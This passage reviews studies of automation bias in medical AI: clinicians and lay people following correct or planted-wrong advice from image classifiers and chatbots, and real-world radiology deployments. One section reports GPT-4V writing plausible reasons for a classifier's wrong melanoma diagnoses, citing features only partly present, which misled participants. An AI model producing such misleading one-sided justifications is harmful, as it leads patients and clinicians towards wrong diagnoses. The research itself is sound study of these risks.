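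Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, while physicians with less experience of X-rays did not. The radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice evidently did not protect them from wrong advice. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice.

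The same willingness to follow advice helps people when the advice is correct. A later paper, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested only correct advice. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was labelled as an AI's and came with marks on the image, and they rated advice labelled as an AI's more highly than advice labelled as a radiologist's.

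In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage from prolonged moisture. Participants first judged images without AI advice, and then made 1,338 decisions with an AI's recommendation. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high after a correct recommendation as after a wrong one. If clinicians were right 50% of the time after wrong advice, for example, an odds ratio of 10 would mean they were right about 91% of the time after correct advice, which is less than twice as often.

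The gains and losses in the wound study roughly cancelled out, so the AI had no clear overall effect on accuracy, even though it changed a great many decisions. Kücking's *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* reports that participants in an earlier wound experiment did not know the recommendations could be wrong, so some deference is unsurprising.

How much correct advice helps and wrong advice harms varies by task. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study of 50 general practitioners judging skin lesions, correct AI advice raised the share of correct diagnoses by about 13 percentage points in everyday cases. Wrong advice lowered it by 24 points, yet the doctors became slightly more confident. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) reports a more worrying result among clinicians choosing antidepressants.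 Wrong advice lowered their agreement with experts from 36% to 30%, while correct advice raised it only to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

### Anchoring and time pressure

The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave percentages instead of categories, so the researchers could also look for anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a person's own estimate towards it, whether or not the number is accurate.

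Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted mixture of the pathologist's unaided estimate (0.55) and the AI's estimate (0.44). The pathologists worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

A weight of 0.44 may be reasonable rather than biased, because averaging two sources is a good policy when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. With the AI, the pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI made real and substantial errors on about half of the images. The pathologists gave it less weight when its estimates were poor, but did not disregard it.

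Rosbach and colleagues also scored each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common method of DNA testing. The pathologists switched to the AI's side of this threshold in 67 of 560 estimates, correcting an error in 29 and introducing one in 38. AI advice can therefore bring estimates closer to the truth on average while moving more of them to the wrong side of an important threshold than to the right side.

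There were 19 of these switches to wrong answers with the countdown and 19 without it. The wrong answers were further from the truth under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but the groups were small and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. A countdown is also a crude imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

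Some of the 38 switches may reflect ordinary inconsistency between the pathologists' two attempts. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports switches that deference cannot explain. Clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing the output of an accurate AI. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's output matched the clinician's correct first answer, so at most 13 of the changes, or 1% of all assessments, could have come from deferring to the AI.

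### Written cases

Clinicians can also follow wrong advice when the tool shows them the text the advice is based on. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested ADIS, a program that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism. It then counts the criteria and suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians and trainees judged four real cases, two of them with ADIS. They made the correct decision 62.5% of the time when ADIS was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

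Participants made four correct decisions out of ten with wrong advice, but the difference from their accuracy with correct advice was not statistically significant. Trainees got all four of their decisions with wrong advice wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four out of six right. Overall accuracy without ADIS was 66.7%, slightly higher than with correct advice, so the experiment offers little evidence that the program helped even when it was right. Participants were about as confident after wrong suggestions as after correct ones.

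One case accidentally tested deference. The researchers had failed to delete a sentence in a child's notes saying that the child had autism, while ADIS suggested that the child did not. Two of the six people who saw this case with ADIS made the correct decision, compared with only three of the six who saw it without ADIS, so the program probably did not cause all of the four errors made with it.

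Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave short fictional cases to 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant saw 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and accepted or rejected each one. They then learned whether the recommendation was correct and gained or lost points accordingly. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and failed to accept 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). The 112 include 26 cases with no recorded response, which the researchers counted as rejections.

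The participants were selective about which recommendations they accepted. They made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had always accepted. They also noticed problems before they received any feedback. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale when the first wrong recommendation appeared, after four correct ones. Across both sets, 28 of the 68 participants still accepted the first wrong recommendation.

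Choudhury and colleagues point out that people may still accept a recommendation they trust less. But accepting a recommendation isn't always deference. The participants never gave their own diagnosis, and most were nurses, who may not usually make such diagnoses. Some of them probably accepted wrong advice because they had no better answer.

### Specialists who gave AI too little weight

Specialists working in their own field have sometimes relied too little on AI advice rather than too much. In 2025 Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions with AI advice, and calculated their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the two ratios defined earlier. According to Choudhury and colleagues' summary, the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, but overall they relied little on the AI and heavily on themselves. This protected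 them fairly well from the AI's mistakes, but it also led them to reject some of its correct advice.

(Küper's 223 dermatologists, the 223 physicians and nurses in the wound study, and the 223 physicians in Vinas and colleagues' two experiments combined are three separate groups. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* gives the same number for the X-ray experiment with correct advice.)

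In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors of reasoning. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. For example, if a prediction should have raised a radiologist's estimate of the chance of disease from 30% to 60%, she might have raised it only to 45%. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the evidence twice.

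In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues argued that unless someone can correct these errors, it is best to give cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings.

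An experiment with members of the public suggests that people's existing beliefs affect how they weigh an AI's advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to estimate the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's assessment, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimates. They changed their estimates most when the assessment contradicted a confident belief, and barely changed them when it agreed with one.

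Agarwal and colleagues interpreted their results using a more conventional model of belief, in which people who are nearly certain should change their beliefs relatively little. That model fitted Kovach and colleagues' data less well than two alternatives did, so a single figure for the weight people give to AI may be misleading. The same pattern appeared whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. Stating an error rate might therefore have made less difference in Vinas and colleagues' experiments than one would hope, although judging ages in photographs is very different from treating patients.

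### Why the results differ

Clinicians can rely too little on a device overall and still often accept its wrong advice. In the earlier worked example, a clinician who is right 80% of the time, and has no further evidence, should always follow a device that is right 90% of the time. Suppose she follows it in only half of their disagreements. Her accuracy is then 85%, so she would do better to defer more. But she also gives up her correct answer in half of the cases where she was right and the device was wrong. An experimenter who looked only at those cases would report severe automation bias, even though comparing her with an ideal reasoner would show under-reliance.

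**Expertise** explains some of the remaining differences. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. Experienced pathologists also moved less towards the AI's output. But experts can also resist good advice. In the ear study, specialist professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. When the professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right 42% of the time. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that experts may benefit less from AI than non-experts, though the evidence is mixed.

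Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the mammography readers whose sensitivity fell to 39% and the dermatologists who relied too little on AI were all specialists working in their own fields.

The effort needed to check an output better explains their results. A reader can examine an area that the AI has marked and dismiss it within seconds, but to catch a cancer that the AI has missed, the reader has to search the whole image. This could explain why the readers handled the AI's false alarms well but its missed cancers badly. Similarly, Vinas and colleagues' physicians saw every outcome, but to use this evidence they had to keep separate mental tallies of treated and untreated patients with each label. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera for the general pattern that people defer more when an output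 is harder to verify.

Difficulty is a related factor, but its effect is less consistent. In the nurse-dominant pilot, participants trusted the AI less on cases they found difficult. In an exploratory analysis, they also distinguished less sharply between correct and wrong recommendations on those cases. But people also follow wrong advice on easy tasks. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a wound task designed to be straightforward, in which unaided people were right 79% of the time. Wrong recommendations about similar images still misled many clinicians in Kücking's experiments.

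People's general attitudes to AI are an even less reliable guide. In the first of Vinas and colleagues' experiments, neither the physicians' attitudes nor their view of the AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. Kücking and colleagues found that trust in AI had no significant effect on accuracy. The review of 45 studies, by contrast, reports that clinicians' attitudes predict how often they accept an AI's recommendations.

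Researchers planted errors in about 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' main set and 52% of the recommendations in the nurse-dominant pilot. Participants in the pilot still accepted half of the wrong advice, even though they received feedback after every case, which suggests that frequent errors don't put people thoroughly on their guard. The tasks and participants differed too much between the two studies to isolate the effect of the error rate, so researchers would need to vary it within a single experiment.

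A high rate of planted errors inflates the number of bad decisions. If clinicians follow half of all wrong recommendations, a tool that is wrong 52% of the time will mislead them in 26% of cases, while one that is wrong 4% of the time will mislead them in 2%. But clinicians may follow a larger share of wrong recommendations when errors are rare, because people who have seen a tool succeed hundreds of times have good reason to trust it and less reason to keep checking.

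## Trials of chatbot advice with physicians and the public

The image readers and classifiers in the experiments above each performed one kind of task, usually producing a label, a mark or a number. A language model can give advice on almost any medical subject, in fluent prose and with reasons. The reasons might help a physician catch a mistake, for example by checking whether a mole described as having an irregular border actually has one. They might also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chatbots also depend more on their users for information, because they have only the symptoms that someone thought to type in, whereas an image reader receives the whole mammogram.

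### Whether access to a model helps

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could consult conventional reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also consult GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

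The physicians with GPT-4 therefore had a source of better answers but gained almost nothing from it. This looks more like under-reliance than deference, though the physicians may also have asked GPT-4 less useful questions than the researchers did when testing it alone.

People who know less about a subject may gain much more from chatbot advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) describes a trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model diagnosed it correctly and none of the others did.

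### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested what happens when the advice is wrong. The study recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

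The researchers offered half of the physicians GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. Their rubric gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, suitable evidence for and against them, and the choice of next diagnostic steps. The researchers also recorded how often participants' top diagnoses were correct.

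| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they do not equal the differences between the averages. The reasoning score may have fallen less than the top-diagnosis score because a physician who adopted a wrong diagnosis could still earn credit for suggesting a sensible test.

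Averaging across all six vignettes also understates the effect, because only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores on the affected vignettes by about 28 points.

However, the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it compared wrong advice with correct advice. Some of the gap may reflect the lack of helpful advice rather than harm from wrong advice. For example, correct advice might have helped a physician make a diagnosis she would have missed on her own, but with wrong advice she would have missed it even if she ignored the advice. Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores, which suggests that the missed help was small, but the rheumatology students' result suggests that it could be large.

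Training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT clearly did not make the physicians immune to its errors. Whether the training helped at all is unknown, because every participant had received it. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with the newer ChatGPT-5.1.)

### One diagnosis, four kinds of explanation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to directly testing whether fluent text increases automation bias. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, they varied how a program explained its diagnosis while keeping the source of the diagnosis the same. *Nature Medicine* published the paper under a different title in August 2026.

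In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. After a short lesson on the warning signs, each person saw 12 images, half of them melanomas. An image classifier diagnosed ten of the images correctly and two incorrectly. Participants were right 69.7% of the time before they saw the classifier's output and 75.8% afterwards.

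Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, among people who judged each image alone before seeing the display.

| Display | All images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence level only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas behind the diagnosis | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
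| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation by GPT-4V | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

News articles about the study give the figures in the last row as "about 13%" and "about 21%". These are percentage points, not relative changes. Ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 points average out to a gain of about 7.7 points over 12 images, which matches the overall averages.

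Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, each photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, and asked it for brief reasons supporting that diagnosis. GPT-4V therefore wrote reasons for the wrong diagnoses too. It rarely invented features, but it often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

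GPT-4V would argue for either diagnosis on request, so a plausible argument from it is weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. A participant could learn something by checking each reason against the photograph, but this takes skill. When the classifier was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor still raised accuracy by about nine points more than poorly rated sets of similar images did. When the classifier was wrong, participants' confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy if they had read a written explanation.

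Xu offers a similar account in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI. He says an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, but a less experienced user may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

Xu and colleagues also attribute the effect to fluency, because a written explanation gives a complete and easily understood account, while a heat map needs interpreting. The experiment can't separate the effect of fluency from that of the reasons themselves, because nobody saw the same reasons in clumsy prose, or fluent prose without any reasons. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone.

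Most of the deference occurred even without a written explanation. A wrong diagnosis shown alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and adding a written explanation lowered it by another 6.5. Neither that further drop nor the extra gain from explanations when the classifier was right was statistically significant on its own. But the gap between the effects of right and wrong diagnoses was significantly wider with written explanations than without them.

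On average, lay people were still better off with the written explanations. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of classifier accuracy, these explanations would be better than a bare diagnosis whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. But an average counts all errors equally, and missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Across all four displays, the AI raised people's accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles, which meant fewer false alarms, but by less than one point on melanomas.

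### Physicians and medical students on a harder task

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians viewed 12 photographs of skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. A different classifier supplied the AI diagnoses and was right about 79% of the time, and GPT-4V again wrote explanations for some participants.

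Before they saw the AI's answer, the physicians' diagnoses were correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any of the four displays, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors.

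The steady average, however, is weak evidence of resilience. The physicians' baseline accuracy was only 11.5%, so it could not fall by more than 11.5 points. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also show no change in accuracy, although she had deferred completely.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers classed people as "deferential" if their final answers were correct only on images that the AI also got right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

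This measure mixes deference with diagnostic ability. Each physician saw only two or three images that the AI was likely to get wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 75% chance of getting all of those images wrong and being classed as deferential. The lower share of physicians classed as deferential could mean that they resisted bad advice or that they were better at diagnosing skin disease.

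The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Deferential lay people, for example, started at 65.8% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. Weaker participants were more likely to be classed as deferential in the first place, though Xu and colleagues may still be right that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

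Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 points with GPT-4V's text, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. The text did help physicians judge their own reliability. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 before they saw any AI output and 0.49 with the text.

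### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to see the AI's answer before giving their own. Physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first, particularly if they read written explanations. In that group, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. The Columbia article presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resilience.

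The evidence for this effect is thin. After adjustment, the difference among physicians with written explanations was about 12 points (p = 0.15). Lay people showed an average increase of about eight points across the four displays. Neither result was statistically significant. For both groups, final accuracy was about the same in either order. Perhaps answering first helps people resist wrong advice but also makes them reject some correct advice, or perhaps the order made no real difference.

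### Whether the physician results conflict

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice. Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice hardly affected physicians' performance compared with their own unaided answers. These results are more compatible than they appear, mainly because the two teams used different comparisons.

Xu's data allow the same comparison as Qazi's. With GPT-4V's explanations, the physicians' accuracy improved by about 22 points more on images where the AI was right than on images where it was wrong. With the diagnosis alone, the gap was about 35 points. Xu's physicians also did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but nearly all of the gap came from the help they got when the AI was right. Qazi's trial might have shown something similar if it had included an unaided group.

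The tasks also differed in how far wrong advice could lower accuracy. Qazi's physicians chose the correct top diagnosis about 90% of the time with unaltered advice, so their accuracy could fall a long way. Xu's physicians found most of their images too hard from the start, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

The studies also used different kinds of errors. Qazi and colleagues chose which cases would contain errors, and could include ones that a physician would otherwise have solved. Xu's physicians saw a classifier's own mistakes, which tended to involve unusual symptoms or distracting features in the image. A person may notice that such a case is odd and trust the output less.

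The order of diagnosis and advice may also have contributed. Xu's main results come from physicians who had already committed to a diagnosis, whereas the physicians in Qazi's study could read ChatGPT's recommendation before forming a view. But Xu's own comparison of the two orders was inconclusive, so this explanation is weaker than the differences in comparison and task.

Xu's result gives little reason to expect physicians to resist wrong advice about patients they could have diagnosed correctly on their own. Qazi's result is more worrying in this respect, but the trial had no unaided group, so it can't show how many correct diagnoses the wrong advice prevented.

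### When the public has to describe the problem

People who consult a chatbot about symptoms have to decide what to mention, unlike Xu's lay participants, whose classifier had the same photographs of moles that they saw. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied such consultations in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

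Participants imagined having the symptoms described in a written scenario. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each had to consult one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before answering. A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and a separate panel of doctors listed the relevant conditions.

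The chatbot groups did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and only 43% of choices across all groups were correct. The chatbot groups did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between 33% and 46%.

Over-trust in bad advice could produce such a result, but most of the failure had other causes. Bean and colleagues counted how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage:

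| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 points on average, happened before participants had a correct suggestion to accept or reject. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people also limited the answers they could get by asking narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress.

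The second drop, of at least 34 points, happened after the model had named a relevant condition. In about half or more of these conversations, the participant's final answer did not include a relevant condition. Over-trust in the model can't easily explain why people left out its correct suggestions. The outcome is under-reliance, but participants may have failed to recognize the good advice more than they rejected it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

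There were also some signs of over-trust. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Someone who followed the second piece of advice could have died without making any obvious error of judgement, since nothing in the conversation would have shown that the advice was wrong. Another participant was much warier and withheld details to test the model's suggestions against them.

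Bean and colleagues did not record what each participant would have decided without a chatbot, so nobody can count how many switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The scenarios were also imaginary, and people might describe real symptoms more fully or follow advice about them more anxiously.

Lay people deferred too readily in Xu's experiment but often missed good advice in Bean's. The form of the advice may explain much of the difference. Xu's participants saw one diagnosis with an argument for it, so following the AI was easy. Bean's participants had to supply the facts, hold a conversation and choose among several possibilities.

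GPT-4, GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger models have followed. Better medical knowledge alone would have done little to help Bean's participants name a relevant condition, because the models they used already named one about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, so a test with simulated users would have made the chatbots look much more helpful than they were.

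A chatbot that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might avoid many of the failures in Bean's trial. But its advice would be more like the single diagnosis in Xu's experiment, which lay people tended to follow even when it was wrong.

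## What happens when diagnostic systems are used in practice

The image-reading experiments and chatbot trials used fictitious or past patients, and in many of them researchers chose which answers would be wrong. In a working hospital, errors arise on their own, and a clinician who follows one can harm a patient. But hospitals rarely record what a clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer, and often nobody establishes the correct answer. Studies of systems in use are therefore poor at measuring deference in a single decision, but they can show how clinicians' behaviour changes over months and years, and sometimes whether patients benefit.

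### Blood clots in the lungs

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied how radiologists diagnose it in a large American hospital system. They used 117,063 CT scans from 2012 to 2024 and the accompanying reports, signed by 389 radiologists. Eight sites introduced an AI program between August 2019 and July 2022. When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

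The AI's results were available for 53,880 scans. Per 1,000 scans, they compared with the radiologists' diagnoses as follows:

| | AI flags a clot | AI flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnoses a clot | 89 | 16 |
| Radiologist diagnoses no clot | 17 | 878 |

On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its negative results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than flags. But a gap like this would appear even if the radiologists never looked at the AI's output, because most scans show no clot. Suppose 10% of patients have a clot, and a radiologist and an AI, working separately and making independent errors, each detect 90% of clots and clear 98% of the other patients. The radiologist would agree with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 75% of its flags.

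The change over time is better evidence that the AI influenced the radiologists. They rejected about 30% of its flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, and the rate roughly levelled off after that. They disagreed with only 2% to 3% of its negative results throughout.

The radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected flags. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more. Some of this spread is noise, since the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and so saw perhaps seven flags a year. Experience made no clear difference. Radiologists who inspected about a quarter of the alerts by moving the cursor over them agreed with 91% of flags, but those who did so rarely and those who did so often both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists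 bypassed the alerts while others examined them closely and found reasons to reject them. If so, radiologists with very different habits can agree with flags equally often.

### Learning or automation bias?

Radiologists may have accepted more flags because they saw that the AI was usually right, or because they stopped checking. Imagine 100 flags, of which 88 are right and 12 are wrong. The same fall in rejections, from 30 to 12, could come about in either of these ways:

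| | Right flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Wrong flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Second year, after learning | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Second year, with automation bias | 9 | 3 | 9 |

After learning, the radiologists make no mistakes on these scans. With automation bias they make 18, as many as in the first year, but in nine of those they now diagnose clots that aren't there. Those patients might needlessly take blood thinners, which can cause bleeding.

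To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which flags were right. Experts who couldn't see the AI's output could reread a sample of flagged scans. A hospital could also hide the AI's result on randomly chosen scans until the radiologist had recorded a diagnosis, which would show what radiologists now decide on their own. An update that made the AI less accurate would provide another test, because radiologists who were still checking its flags would start to reject more of them.

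Other explanations are possible. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability. The flags or the patients may also have changed. If radiologists had simply accepted more flags of the same quality, the share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot should have risen by about two percentage points. It was 10.1% before the AI and 10.3% with it, although other changes could have hidden a rise.

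Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used follow-up scans to see how disagreements turned out. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days.

| First scan | Second scan: both find no clot | Second scan: both find a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist finds a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Only the AI found a clot | 65% | 31% | 4% |

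The second scans are weak evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right the first time. Clots can dissolve within a month, especially with treatment, so radiologists who diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice were not necessarily wrong at least 54% of the time. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second only 36% of the time. New clots can also form, so the 31% in the bottom row were not necessarily clots that the radiologist had missed. Judging by the percentages, there were only 48 patients in the top row and 26 in the bottom one, and doctors presumably ordered second scans for the patients who still worried them.

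In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% after the AI arrived. They describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the rise is more than chance would easily explain. However, the period with AI included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from changes this large.

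### Breast screening before modern AI

Breast screening has the longest record, because American clinics began using computer-aided detection in the late 1990s. These older programs marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. They did well in early tests, but studies of their use in ordinary practice found disappointing results.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published an analysis of about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, without a clear increase in the number of cancers found. The programs marked many healthy breasts, and radiologists seem to have acted on some of those marks, which would be commission errors.

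In a 2015 study, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 newer digital mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection and 130,000 that they read without it. Radiologists found about four cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. More worryingly, among 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer that was present were about half as high when they used it. This looks like omission error, with radiologists passing over cancers that the program had not marked. But neither comparison was randomised, and facilities or radiologists may have used the software on different kinds of patients.

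### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women (HealthDay, 2026) in Sweden's public screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them (Lund University).

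The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They include cancers that readers missed and cancers that grew later.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | about 80% | about 74% |

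An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false positives. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That overstates the result. The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did show that. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

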